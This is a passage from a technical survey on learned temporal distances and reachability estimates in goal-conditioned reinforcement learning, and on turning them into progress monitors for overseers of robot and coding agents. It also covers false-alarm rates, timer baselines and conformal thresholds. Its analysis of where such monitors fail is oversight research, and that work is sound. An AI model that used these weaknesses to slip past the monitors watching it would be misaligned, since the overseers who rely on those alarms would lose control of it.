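| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Humanoid, large maze, stitch | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Raising γ barely changed the order in three cases and made it worse in the fourth. So following the rule of thumb for γ is necessary for long distances but not sufficient, because training errors change as γ rises.

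For an overseer, 0.71 means that 29% of checks made 100 steps apart would show no progress, or movement away from the goal, in runs that were going well. OTA reduces this to 6%. Every run in the test was near-optimal, so these figures measure only false alarms, not whether the value drops when an agent gets stuck or wanders off. The plots of OTA's distances rescale each curve to the same range, so they don't show whether the distances give the right number of steps.

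These results also show how loosely success tracks order. In the giant ant maze, HIQL put 91% of the pairs in the right order and reached the goal in 2% of attempts. OTA did only slightly better on order, at 94%, but reached the goal in 37%. (For the humanoid mazes the paper gives two conflicting sets of success rates for HIQL, so the order figures are the safer comparison there.)

### Pushing states apart

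Quasimetric RL does without both the discount and the chain of updates. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*, leave the rewards undiscounted, so the best possible value is simply minus the number of steps on the shortest route. They represent the distance d with a network whose output is always a quasimetric, and train it to

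maximise the average of d(s, g) over random pairs of states,
subject to d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′.

If steps have different costs, each step's own cost replaces the 1.

Wang and colleagues compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The shortest chain goes taut first, and its length is the distance between the objects. In the corridor, ten recorded steps lead from cell 0 to cell 10. Each step has a length of at most 1, so the triangle inequality limits d(0, 10) to 10, and the maximisation pushes it up to that limit. A recorded seven-step shortcut would lower the limit to 7. With the one-way door between cells 5 and 6, the limit is 1 going through the door and 12 going back. If the detour is closed, no series of recorded steps leads back, so the distance back has no upper limit.

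Every pair can reach its limit at the same time, because the true shortest-path distance is itself a quasimetric that satisfies every constraint, and no permitted function exceeds it for any pair. Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning the Minimum Action Distance* by induction on the length of the path. The result holds if the network is flexible enough and the recordings cover the necessary steps. It doesn't matter how often the recorded agents chose well, because a turn that one agent in a thousand took puts the same limit on the distance as a turn that everyone took.

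The argument assumes *determinism*, meaning that the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. When outcomes depend partly on chance, the constraints treat every recorded outcome as one the agent could have chosen, so even an exact solution is only a lower bound on the steps needed. The assumption fails, for example, for a coding agent that depends on a web service that occasionally times out.

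In practice, Wang and colleagues enforce the constraint only on average, limiting the mean square of the excess to 0.25². If every step were 0.25 too long, all distances would be 25% too long, and an overseer could rescale them. But the same limit allows one step in a hundred to be 2.5 too long while the rest are exact. The maximisation gains most from stretching steps that are rare in the recordings but shared by many routes, such as the only doorway between two rooms. An agent about to go through that doorway could therefore appear further from the goal than it is.

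Quasimetric RL also weakens the push on pairs that are already far apart, because training often converged slowly when every pair was pushed equally hard. With the default setting, a pair at a distance of 500 gets about half the push of a nearby pair, and a pair at 1,000 gets less than 1%. The ideal solution stays the same, but the training signal for the longest distances is very weak, so quasimetric RL has a horizon even without a discount factor.

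The objective can be used without data on the agent's actions. *VLD* (2025), a robot navigation paper, tests a version that uses only consecutive camera frames, so an overseer with recordings of states but not actions could still train a distance this way.

### Distances from intervals

For the network that represents the distance, Wang and colleagues use the *interval quasimetric embeddings* of Wang and Isola. An encoder turns each state into a table of numbers. For two states with tables u and v, row i contributes

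dᵢ(u, v) = total length covered by the intervals from uᵢⱼ to max(uᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ), over all columns j,

where overlapping stretches count once. The simplest version adds up the rows. An interval has positive length only where the number rises from u to v, so the distance can differ between the two directions. The one-way door needs just two rows with one number each. If cell 5 has the numbers (0, 12) and cell 6 has (1, 0), the trip from 5 to 6 raises only the first number, by 1, and the trip back raises only the second, by 12.

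The triangle inequality holds because, for any third state v, the trips from u to v and from v to w together cover everything that the direct trip from u to w covers. If a point on an interval from u up to w lies below v's number, the trip from u to v covers it. Otherwise, the trip from v to w does.

Wang and Isola prove that a version which mixes the largest row with the average row can exactly represent any quasimetric on a finite set of states, as long as all its distances are finite. Doubling every number in the tables also doubles the distance, so training can keep pushing states apart without reaching a maximum distance. An earlier design was hard to train because each of its components stayed below 1. The network's outputs can be misleading for infinite distances, which the proof does not cover. In their test on web pages, the simplest version gave an average distance of 118 links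 for pairs with no path between them, so an overseer would have to know that 118 here means the page is unreachable.

### Checks against true distances

Wang and colleagues tested quasimetric RL on MountainCar, in which a car has to build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the car's positions and velocities into 25,600 states, few enough to compute every true distance. After training on recordings of random driving, quasimetric RL produced distance maps that looked closest to the true ones. This comparison is visual, and the scores reported beside it measure control of the car rather than the accuracy of the distances.

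Quasimetric RL and Q-learning, a standard temporal-difference method, scored almost the same over nine varied goals when Q-learning used the same kind of quasimetric network (85.55 and 85.53). Q-learning's maps missed much of the finer detail, but the scores don't reflect this.

A monitor needs to know how well learned distances match true ones, so the comparison by Steccanella and colleagues is useful. They built environments with known shortest distances, then measured how well the learned distances correlated with the true ones and how much the ratio of the two varied between pairs of states. The variation is more useful to an overseer, because a learned distance that is always 1.5 times the true one is easy to correct, while one that is sometimes half and sometimes double is not.

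Quasimetric RL was less accurate than the paper's method in every environment tested. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that Quasimetric RL relies mainly on single steps, while the paper's method also uses longer gaps between states in a run. The datasets were small, with 100 runs in the grid worlds and 1,000 in the mazes. For the walking ant, the "true" distance was the shortest path through the maze's grid, not the number of steps the ant would take.

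Ahn and colleagues found that quasimetric RL also scales poorly to complicated bodies. When they used its distance to train the high-level policy, the agent reached 76% of goals in the giant ant maze, almost the same as OTA's 77%. With the humanoid, it reached only 12%, compared with 92% for OTA. They blame the training procedure, which has to maximise the distances and enforce the constraints at the same time.

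### Combining long steps with the triangle inequality

*Multistep quasimetric estimation* (MQE), the method that Zheng and colleagues published in November 2025, goes back to discounted updates but keeps the quasimetric network. From a recorded state s and action a, it picks a waypoint w that the same run reached k steps later, and trains the distance to satisfy

exp(−d((s, a), g)) = γᵏ · E[exp(−d(w, g))].

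With k = 1, this is the second condition of temporal metric distillation. In most tests, MQE uses k = 1 a fifth of the time and otherwise draws k at random, averaging around 20 steps before a cap is applied. Varying k was essential. In the giant humanoid maze with short recordings, MQE reached 26.5% of goals, and 22.1% without the extra share of single steps. It reached none with k fixed at 1 and 1.7% with k fixed at 50.

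Zheng and colleagues also built a "colossal" ant maze, 50% larger in each dimension than the giant one, where a trip can take 4,000 steps. Trained only on stretches of about four metres, MQE reached 27.6% of the goals, while none of the seven other methods reached more than 0.5%. In tests on a real robot arm, MQE placed four objects one after another in 2 of 15 attempts, and the other three methods never succeeded. The training recordings each showed a single task.

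All of these figures measure the policy. The distances appear only as heat maps of one maze, with no comparison to step counts and no test of whether their order is correct. It is also harder to tell which policy the distances describe. The stretch from s to the waypoint follows the recorded agent's path, including any detours, but a further condition lets the agent choose its next action freely. The accompanying proof guarantees a policy at least as good as the recorded one, but not the best one. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) adds that MQE can be sensitive to cases where the quasimetric assumption doesn't fit the task.

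On the giant humanoid dataset where MQE reached 26.5%, Ahn and colleagues report 79% for OTA, so the triangle inequality is not the only way to cover long distances. MQE's paper does not compare MQE with OTA.

The newest variant of quasimetric RL, ReQRL, changes the constraints instead. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, point out that limits on recorded steps don't determine how the distance should change along other possible movements. *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning* (2025) had already limited how fast the distance can change in any direction, as if the agent could move equally fast every way. A car can't drive directly sideways, but it can shift sideways by combining turns with driving forwards and backwards. ReQRL therefore estimates which movements are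 possible within several steps, and requires the most useful of them to shorten the distance by exactly the time it takes. It also discourages distances that would lead the agent into a wall.

In the large humanoid maze with short recordings, ReQRL reached 89% of goals, compared with 63% for the equal-speed method and 3% for quasimetric RL. The humanoid touched a wall in 6% of time steps, compared with 18% under quasimetric RL. These results again measure behaviour, and the main experiments do not compare the distances with real step counts. The method also describes each state by a few coordinates that the researchers select in advance. Such coordinates are natural in a maze but have no obvious equivalent for the files on a coding agent's disk. The success rates are also less reliable than they look, because when Yamada and colleagues reran OTA on the giant ant maze with short recordings,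 it reached 3% of goals, whereas Ahn and colleagues had reported 37%.

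## How are distances and reachability learned from recorded time gaps?

Contrastive scores, value functions and quasimetric constraints estimate temporal distance indirectly, but the time gaps in recordings can also be used directly as labels. If a robot was at a door at step 40 and at a table at step 65, the label for that pair is 25 steps. A run of 1,000 steps supplies about half a million such pairs. Researchers have used these gaps to classify pairs as near or far, to train models to predict the gap itself, and to rank one state as nearer than another.

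### Near or far

Savinov and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, trained a network on pairs of camera images from an agent's own exploration, labelled near if they were at most k steps apart and far if they were much further apart. The agent kept a memory of what it had seen in the current episode, and earned a bonus whenever the network predicted that a new image was more than k steps from everything in that memory. This encouraged the agent to look for places that take effort to reach.

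A classifier of this kind can't tell 100 steps from 1,000. *Semi-parametric Topological Memory for Navigation*, also from 2018, avoided this limit by linking recorded images that the network classed as near and then finding the shortest chain of links to the goal. If each link is at most k steps long, a chain of n links puts the goal at most nk steps away. One false link can make the goal seem much closer than it is, because the shortest chain tends to use it. For example, if the network linked two similar-looking corridors at opposite ends of a building, the link would create a false shortcut between them.

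The near-or-far label is still in use. *Temporal-Distance-JEPA* (Bai and Xiong, 2026) compares its method with RC-aux, which trains a planner's network to distinguish states the planner can reach within its step budget from those it could reach only later. This training, combined with some training in longer-range prediction, raised the planner's success rate at moving a cube from 68.0% to 81.6%.

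The classifier's output is the share of near pairs among similar training pairs, not an estimate of reachability. Adding more far pairs would lower it without making anything harder to reach. If both images in a pair always come from the same run, every training pair is one where the agent got from the first location to the second.

### Predicting the gap

*Dynamical distance learning*, which Hartikainen and colleagues introduced in 2019, keeps the number. A network d sees two states from one run and learns to predict the gap between them by minimising the average of

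(d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))², for i < j.

*Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) sorts the possible gaps into bins and predicts the bin instead, to make the problem easier. In both versions, only runs that reached the second state have labels, so the network learns the average gap among those runs alone.

*Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Akella, 2023) gives a four-state example in which regression on time gaps badly misleads an agent. One action reaches the goal in one step with probability p and otherwise traps the agent, while the other always reaches the goal in two steps. Regression gives distances of 1 and 2 whatever p is, so the agent chooses the risky action even if it fails nine times out of ten. At that failure rate, with a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the expected discounted penalty is 90.1 for the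 risky action and 1.99 for the safe one.

These averages can also violate the triangle inequality. Suppose one run in ten goes from state 1 to state 2, and one in ten of those continues to state 6 while the rest get stuck. The other runs take a three-step route from 1 to 6. The learned distance is one step from 1 to 2 and one from 2 to 6, but 2.99 from 1 to 6, because nearly all the runs that reached state 6 took the longer route.

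Adding examples of unreachable goals is hard because a finite recording can't establish that a state is unreachable, and the correct label would be infinite. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) predicts probabilities for bins of step counts partly because an ordinary network can't output an infinite value. As a workaround, Bai and Xiong pair states from different runs and train the distance between them to exceed a fixed margin, which is wrong whenever the two states are close.

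*TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) learns the time gap between two frames from video alone, without actions or a goal image. For frames u and v of a demonstration with T frames, the label is (v − u)/(T − 1), the gap as a fraction of the whole video, which is negative when the frames are in reverse order. Every demonstration succeeds, so these reversed pairs are the closest the data comes to showing failure. Without them, the model scored failed grasps as partial successes, and agents that learned from its scores did much worse on two of the tasks. Training also samples short gaps more often, in proportion to 1/gap, so that the model can detect the progress made in a single step.

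Adding up the predictions for neighbouring frames gives a running progress score. In one failed attempt to open a window, a simulated robot made the opening motion in mid-air without touching the handle. The scores of three earlier methods rose misleadingly, but TimeRewarder's rose only when the robot made real contact. An overseer would want this behaviour, although Liu and colleagues picked this attempt by hand. They also measured how well the scores followed the order of frames in new demonstrations. TimeRewarder did best, but those videos all show experts succeeding, and a step counter would have got a perfect result.

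A single image may also fail to identify the state. Suppose a robot's hand passes a spot on its way to a drawer, four steps before the task ends, and again on its way back, one step before the end. The images are identical, so the model learns the average, 2.5 steps, for both. With several frames of history, the model could tell the two moments apart. Liu and colleagues name frequent back-and-forth motion as the method's main weakness.

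### Ranking near before far

A ranking method discards the size of the gap and keeps the order. Yu and Ye (2026), in *Time-to-Goal*, take three moments from one recording: an anchor, a near state some steps later, and a far state later still. The loss is

max(0, m + d(anchor, near) − d(anchor, far)),

which is zero once the far state is farther from the anchor than the near state by at least m, here set to 1. The resulting distance has no unit. It can indicate which of two states is closer to the goal, but not how many steps remain.

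Yu and Ye built it to replace a distance that works badly over long ranges. LeWorldModel, a 2026 network that their method and Bai and Xiong's both build on, turns camera images into lists of numbers called *latents* and predicts how actions will change them. Its planner tries out candidate actions in the model and prefers those whose predicted latents lie closest to the goal's in a straight line. Nothing in the training ties this distance to time. Yu and Ye split the average squared distance between states k steps apart into two parts:

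D(k) = B(k) − 2q(k).

B depends on the averages and the spread of the latents, and q on how strongly the two states vary together. The measured B hardly changed with k, so nearly all the information about time was in q. But q levels off once two states are so far apart that they are almost unrelated. If the correlation between them falls by a fifth with every step, going from one step apart to two adds 16% of the maximum squared distance, while going from 20 to 21 adds only 0.2%. A discounted value function flattens far from the goal in much the same way.

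The replacement, a network on top of the latents, is 1.6% the size of the original model. It raised average success over four tasks from 32.7% to 63.0%. On a cube-grasping task, the planner succeeded in 63.3% of attempts when it scored only the last predicted state, but in 4.0% when it averaged the distance over all predicted states. Yu and Ye suggest that the arm must first prepare its grasp, and that the states it passes through while doing so may still be far from the goal by the learned distance. An overseer who expected the distance to fall steadily could mistake this preparation for a stall.

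Training and monitoring also don't quite match, because the training triples compare two later states with one earlier state, while an overseer compares two earlier states with one later goal. Because the distance is symmetric, it can't represent a one-way door.

### The reachability curve

None of these distances includes the chance that the agent never arrives. The *reachability curve* does. For every number of steps h, it gives the probability of arriving within h steps,

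F(h) = P(H ≤ h),

where H is the hitting time. For a fixed policy the curve never falls as h grows, and the other measures follow from it:

- The chance of ever arriving is the level at which the curve settles, F(∞).
- The median time is the first h at which F(h) reaches one half. If the curve settles below one half, there is no finite median.
- The expected time is the sum of 1 − F(h) over h = 0, 1, 2, …, and is infinite if the curve settles below 1. Dividing F(h) by F(∞) first gives the expected time among runs that arrive, which is close to what regression on gaps estimates.
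- The successor distance is −log[(1 − γ) Σ γʰ F(h)].

The table compares three agents that start in cell 0 of the corridor and head for cell 10. In 60% of runs, the third agent falls through a trapdoor in cell 9.

| Agent | Within 10 steps | Within 50 | Within 200 | Ever | Median | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always steps right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| Flips a coin | 0.1% | 28% | 87% | 100% | 83 | 110 |
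| Always steps right, trapdoor | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | none | infinite |

The agent facing the trapdoor is more likely than the coin-flipper to reach the goal within 50 steps but less likely to reach it within 200, so no single number could rank the two correctly for both deadlines. The successor distance with γ = 0.99 converts to 101 steps for the agent facing the trapdoor and 84 for the coin-flipper. Regression on gaps would estimate ten steps for the agent facing the trapdoor, as if the trapdoor weren't there.

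Naderian, Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues (2020), in *C-Learning*, learn a curve of this kind by giving the network the number of steps left as an extra input. Their C(s, a, g, h) is the probability of reaching g within h steps if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. It equals 1 at the goal and 0 anywhere else once h is zero. In all other cases, with s′ the next state,

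C(s, a, g, h) = E[maxₐ′ C(s′, a′, g, h − 1)].

The network can learn the probability of arriving within h steps from single recorded steps. Naderian and colleagues also considered the probability of arriving in exactly h steps, but that is harder to learn because it can jump up and down as h increases. For example, if an agent on a checkerboard moves one square at a time and never diagonally, it can get from a dark square to a light one only in an odd number of steps, so the probability is zero for every even h.

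Because the formula takes a maximum, each point on the curve describes the best policy for that deadline, and the best policy may change with the deadline. Naderian and colleagues show this on a simulated frozen lake, where the agent sometimes slips sideways. With 6 steps available, the agent took the direct path past the holes, and with 24 it went around them. Subtracting C at 6 steps from C at 24 steps therefore doesn't give the chance that any one agent arrives between those deadlines. As with distances, a forecast for the present agent must use that agent's own choices instead of the maximum.

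Akella instead learns a separate probability for each number of steps. The outputs of a classifier over gaps normally add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that the agent arrives. Akella lets each output vary independently between 0 and 1, and trains it to distinguish states that really came h steps later from random ones. With ideal training, the output Cₕ satisfies

Cₕ/(1 − Cₕ) = P(sₕ = g | s, a)/p(g).

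If the agent stays at the goal once it gets there, being there at step h is the same as having arrived within h steps, so the numerator on the right is F(h). For an agent already at the goal, the numerator is 1. Dividing the first ratio by the second cancels the unknown p(g) and leaves F(h), the reachability curve, much as subtracting two contrastive scores gave the successor distance.

In Akella's tests, agents that used regressed time gaps to choose actions failed at almost every task, while agents that used the separate probabilities had a good success rate on all of them. Akella also found that the predicted times were well calibrated on a simulated pushing task, but checked this only for goals five and ten steps away. An overseer of long runs would need to do the same check for goals hundreds or thousands of steps away.

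### Learned distances against recorded gaps

More recently, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested longer gaps in *Directed Temporal Representations for Offline Visual Control*. They use the recorded gap as the label up to eight steps. For longer gaps, the label is eight plus the network's own estimate of the remaining distance from the state eight steps later. As in many value-learning methods, the loss favours quicker routes. They tested the network on new recordings, with 200 pairs of states at every gap from 1 to 100 steps. The last column of the table gives the agent's success rate for goals 25 recorded steps away.

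| Task | Average error, gaps of 1–8 steps | Rank correlation, gaps of 1–100 | Distance falls after one step | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 1.55 | 0.845 | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| TwoRoom (navigation) | 1.51 | 0.800 | 65.8% | 100% |
| Reacher (moving a jointed arm) | 1.62 | 0.510 | 59.4% | 100% |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 0.74 | 0.221 | 72.4% | 96.0% |

PushT has the best long-range results of the four, but the distance still did not fall after almost one in five recorded steps. An overseer who checked it at every step would therefore see many false setbacks. On six other tasks, the rank correlation ranged from 0.53 to 0.74, and the distance fell after 60.4% to 84.9% of steps.

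When gaps are spread evenly from one to eight steps, always guessing 4.5 gives an average error of 2.0 steps. The learned distance's short-range error is much lower than this only on Cube, which has by far the lowest correlation over longer gaps.

Success rates again did not reliably indicate accuracy. The Reacher agent reached every goal, although the correlation was only 0.510. Of the six further tasks, a point-maze task scored highest on both measures, but the agent reached only 11.3% of its goals, compared with 28.7% for plain imitation.

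Bai and Xiong report the same split on PushT. Their learned distance had a rank correlation of 0.914 with the recorded time gap, compared with 0.785 for the straight-line distance between latents. But planning succeeded in only 69.0% of attempts with the learned distance, compared with 86.0% with the straight-line distance. Most of the extra failures came after the arm had touched the block, when the exact position and angle matter more than the time remaining. These failures are weak evidence against using the learned distance to measure progress.

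Rank correlations over a wide range of gaps also hide how poorly a distance may separate states that are close together in time, since most random pairs differ a lot and telling 10 steps from 90 is easy. In a harder test, Yu and Ye compared two states five steps apart, both 90 to 115 steps before the same goal, and counted how often the later state had the lower distance. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The straight-line distance was right in 53.44% of comparisons in an ant maze and 50.27% in a four-room maze, while Time-to-Goal was right in 67.69% and 61.53%. The recordings came from agents steering by Time-to-Goal, which may have favoured it.

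### Recorded time and needed time

All of these labels treat the time a recording took as the time the task needs. Bai and Xiong point out that a recorded gap is only an upper limit on the shortest possible time, and equals it only if the recorded agent took the quickest route.

Suppose nine recorded agents walk straight down the corridor, and a tenth paces between cells 5 and 4 for 200 steps before going on to the goal. The tenth agent's visits to cell 5 are labeled 205, 203, 201 and so on down to 5, while each of the other agents contributes a single label of 5. If training uses every pair equally often, the slowest run has the most influence because it supplies the most pairs. The average label for cell 5 is then about 97 steps, although nine of the ten agents needed only five.

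A pause distorts the labels differently. If every recording contains a 30-step wait during which nothing visible changes, the same image appears with labels that differ by up to 30 steps, and the network learns their average. Its estimate drops by about 15 steps when the wait begins, stays flat, and drops by another 15 when the wait ends. The labels also depend on how time is measured. An overnight wait for a manager's approval may be one step in a log of actions but fourteen hours in a log of timestamps.

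If an operator works at half speed throughout, every time gap doubles but the order of moments stays the same, so a ranking loss is unaffected. Dividing each gap by the length of the video, as TimeRewarder does, also cancels a constant difference in speed. Neither method corrects for an uneven pace. If an operator spends 90% of a video threading a needle and 10% sewing, the threading counts as 90% of the progress. Ranking doesn't correct for detours either, because a later moment counts as closer to the goal even while the agent is walking away from it.

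Hejna, Gao and Sadigh (2023), in *Distance Weighted Supervised Learning for Offline Interaction Data*, correct for slow recordings more directly. They learn how often each gap k occurs between a state and a goal, and then take a soft minimum:

d(s, g) = −α log E[exp(−k/α)].

A small α gives a result close to the shortest recorded gap, and a large α gives the average, approximately. For cell 5 in the pacing example, α = 1 gives about 7.4 steps instead of 97. The result is the successor distance converted into steps, with γ = exp(−1/α), except that the average covers only the runs that arrived, so the trapdoor still has no effect. Hejna and colleagues assume determinism, as quasimetric RL does, so a lucky run can make the distance too short.

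Treating recorded time as the time needed also affects the accuracy tests. If the recorded agents wandered, a perfect measure of the shortest time would correlate poorly with the recorded gaps, and a distance that included the extra time would correlate better. Yuan and colleagues therefore treat the recorded gap as a reference for how long the run took, not for the shortest time to the goal. The correlation of 0.221 on Cube could come from an inaccurate distance or from roundabout recordings. Telling the two apart would require tasks with known shortest times, like those Steccanella and colleagues built.

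## How does a distance become a progress reading and an alarm?

An overseer who reads a distance of 130 steps still needs to know how long the whole task is and how long the agent has been working on it. The procedure for turning the distance into an alarm is:

1. Choose a reference for the goal g, such as the final state of a successful run.
2. Compute the distance to it from the present state, d(sₜ, g).
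3. Divide by the distance at the start, d(s₀, g), to get the share of the task remaining.
4. Subtract the share that successful runs have left at the same time, 1 − t/μ, where μ is their average length. The difference is the *progress residual*.
5. Raise an alarm the first time the residual exceeds a threshold δ.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) defined this residual in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, a study of robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their probe on the policy's activations estimates the remaining share and replaces the first three items on the list.

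Suppose successful runs average 200 steps, and the distance at the start is also 200. At step 120, a run on schedule has 0.40 of the task left. If the distance is still 130 steps, the estimated share left is 0.65 and the residual is 0.65 − 0.40 = 0.25. The alarm goes off if the threshold is 0.20, because the residual exceeds it.

When the starting distance equals μ, the residual can also be written as

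residual = (t + d(sₜ, g) − μ)/μ.

The agent has used 120 steps and needs another 130, so it should finish at step 250. That is 50 steps late, or a quarter of a normal run. With a threshold of 0.20, the alarm goes off as soon as the forecast finish is later than step 240.

The choice of reference in item 1 matters because a single state is often too specific. Many different disk states would satisfy "all tests pass". *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) trains robots on sets of acceptable states instead. One of its value functions gives the distance as a share of the longest run allowed, so with a limit of 1,000 steps, a 200-step task starts at 0.2.

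Dividing by the starting distance makes every task start at 1 and removes the factor log(1/γ) from a successor distance. But every later reading then depends on a single estimate made at the start, where the agent is usually farthest from the goal and distances are often least accurate. If the network estimates the starting distance as 160 steps instead of 200, a later distance of 130 steps reads as 81% remaining instead of 65%.

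### The timer inside the monitor

At step 240, the expected share in the example is −0.20. Any run still unfinished at that step has a residual above 0.20, even if it is one step from finishing, so late in a run this monitor works only as a timeout.

The monitor is useful only if it raises the alarm earlier than a timer would. If an agent is on schedule and then stops making progress, the residual grows by 1/200 per step and reaches the threshold after 40 steps. An agent that gets stuck at step 20 therefore sets off the alarm at about step 60, which is 180 steps before a timer set to 240 steps. If it gets stuck at step 190, the alarm comes only ten steps before the timer. An agent that works steadily at half speed sets off the alarm at step 80, even if it would have succeeded at step 400.

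If a constant replaces the learned distance, so that the estimated share is always 0.5, the residual reaches 0.20 at step 140 in every run that lasts that long, and its peak depends only on the length of the run. In many robot benchmarks, a run stops as soon as it succeeds, while a failing run continues to the step limit. If each run's score is its peak residual and every success comes before the limit, this useless monitor gets an AUROC of 1.0.

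*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) measured this effect on simulated robot-arm tasks. Successful runs took a median of 13 planning decisions and failed runs took 28, and the number of decisions alone predicted failure with an AUROC of 1.000. The table shows how limiting the comparison to the first five decisions, which every run reached, affected four other signals.

| Signal | AUROC, whole run | AUROC, first five decisions |
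|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to rewording of the instruction | 0.836 | 0.480 |
| Sensitivity to changes in the camera image | 0.959 | 0.444 |
| Sensitivity to noise in the activations | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| Disagreement between successive plans | 1.000 | 0.629 |

Only 14 of the 500 runs failed, too few for the last column to rule out a modest signal. In a harder version with 51 failures, sensitivity to rewording reached 0.600 over the first five decisions, while the other three signals stayed between 0.51 and 0.52.

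Recorded demonstrations can have the same problem. In *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026), four measures perfectly separated defective recordings from good ones. After the researchers cut every recording to 324 steps, the score for path length fell to 0.500 and the scores for the other three fell to between 0.44 and 0.76.

Every evaluation of a progress monitor therefore needs a timer-only baseline with the same false-alarm rate. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) scores each run by its peak residual and compares its monitor with many others, but not with a timer, so its AUROC of 0.909 in simulation is hard to interpret. *SAFE* (2025), a failure detector that reads a policy's activations, also uses each run's maximum score, which is a problem if successful runs stop early.

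Another safeguard is to compare only the runs that are still going at each step, as *Paraphrase Consensus* did for its harder version. Sensitivity to rewording gave an AUROC of about 0.6 from the first decision to the seventh. By the twelfth, the activation and planning signals had overtaken it, at 0.70 to 0.79. Most successful runs had finished by then, so the late AUROCs measure how well the signals separate failures from mainly slow successes.

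Average detection time alone is not enough to evaluate a detector either. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) points out that a detector that immediately flags every run has an excellent detection time but is useless.

*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (Sheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a timer and a monitor. The timer went off at 1.2 times the 75th percentile of successful finishing times or at step 100, whichever was later. The monitor waited until the same moment, then went off if the robot arm's motion had collapsed. After either alarm, a script moved the arm back to an earlier position and let the policy try again. On a hammering task, the timer raised the success rate by 15.3 percentage points and the monitor by 14.9. A more elaborate system with a learned correction raised it by 13.5 points, but the differences between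 the three were too small to be clear. None of them clearly helped on the other three tasks.

The monitor could not go off before the timer, so this comparison provides little evidence about early warning. But it does suggest that checking whether the arm had stalled added nothing after the deadline.

A timeout also doesn't prove that a run failed. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 11.8% of the timed-out runs that received a grade had passed. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) explains that a short timeout causes unnecessary retries and a long one causes delay, but that reports of progress can help in choosing between them. A progress score could similarly help an overseer decide which late runs deserve more time.

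### Sentinel's two detectors

A monitor that checks whether a robot is behind schedule reacts slowly when the robot is visibly out of control. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces Sentinel, which combines a fast detector of erratic behaviour with a slower check on progress.

The fast detector, STAC, uses the fact that the policy plans several actions ahead, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap in time. STAC measures how much the overlapping parts differ and adds up the differences over the run. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold set from successful runs. This catches a robot that jitters between two ways around an obstacle. Because the total can only grow, the alarm also depends on how long the run has lasted, though the total did grow faster in failing runs.

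The slower check catches robots that stall or confidently put an object in the wrong place. A *vision-language model*, which takes images and text, receives a video of the run so far and a description of the task, writes out its reasoning, and answers "ok" or "failure". Agia and colleagues also give it the elapsed time and the time limit, because it is otherwise hard to tell a slow robot from a failing one. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, which is acceptable for a stall but too slow for an imminent collision.

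In simulations where most failures were of this steadier kind, STAC alone detected 44% of them and the combination detected 93%, while the false-alarm rate rose by 7%. With a real robot pushing a chair, Sentinel detected all ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successful runs. These tests included alternative methods that measured how unusual the images were or how uncertain the actions were, but did not include a timer.

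Outright stalls are a minority of robot failures. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) classed 12% to 30% of failures as "stuck or no progress", depending on the policy and the tasks. On a real robot, 57% of failures were failed grasps. A failed grasp should also stop the distance from decreasing, but a residual would show it only once the robot was far enough behind schedule.

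### Setting the threshold

The threshold of 0.20 was arbitrary. *Conformal calibration* uses only successful runs to set a threshold with a known false-alarm rate. Given 99 successful runs, the overseer records the peak residual of each and takes the 95th smallest peak as the threshold. If a new successful run comes from the same source as the old ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. Because the calculation uses peaks, that 5% applies to the whole run, however often the overseer checks.

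For n runs and a false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest peak, where k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) both calibrate on peak scores like this. Guaranteeing a rate of 5% takes at least 19 runs. Agia and colleagues had only ten for the chair-pushing robot, and a threshold taken from ten scores cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eleven. The guaranteed rate is an average over possible calibration sets. With a 5% target and 99 runs per set, about one set in twenty gives a true rate of 9% or higher.

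Calibration also determines the built-in timeout. A successful run of length T ends with no steps remaining, so its final residual is T/μ − 1 and its peak is at least that high. Suppose μ is 200 steps and the 95th fastest of the 99 runs took 230. A plain timer with the same guarantee would go off after step 230. The residual's threshold can't be below 230/200 − 1 = 0.15, and noise in the estimates may raise it to 0.20, which moves the timeout to step 240. A noisy progress score is therefore better than a timer only if it catches enough failures early to make up for catching the rest later.

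The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changes that can break it, including a different environment, a different operator, worn hardware and drifting sensors. A new task can break it too. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) applied thresholds from familiar tasks to new ones and found that the scores of successful runs stayed similar. In *Paraphrase Consensus*, however, a threshold meant to flag 10% of decisions flagged 39% on another set of tasks. Calibrating on runs that mostly took one route can also cause false alarms on another valid route.

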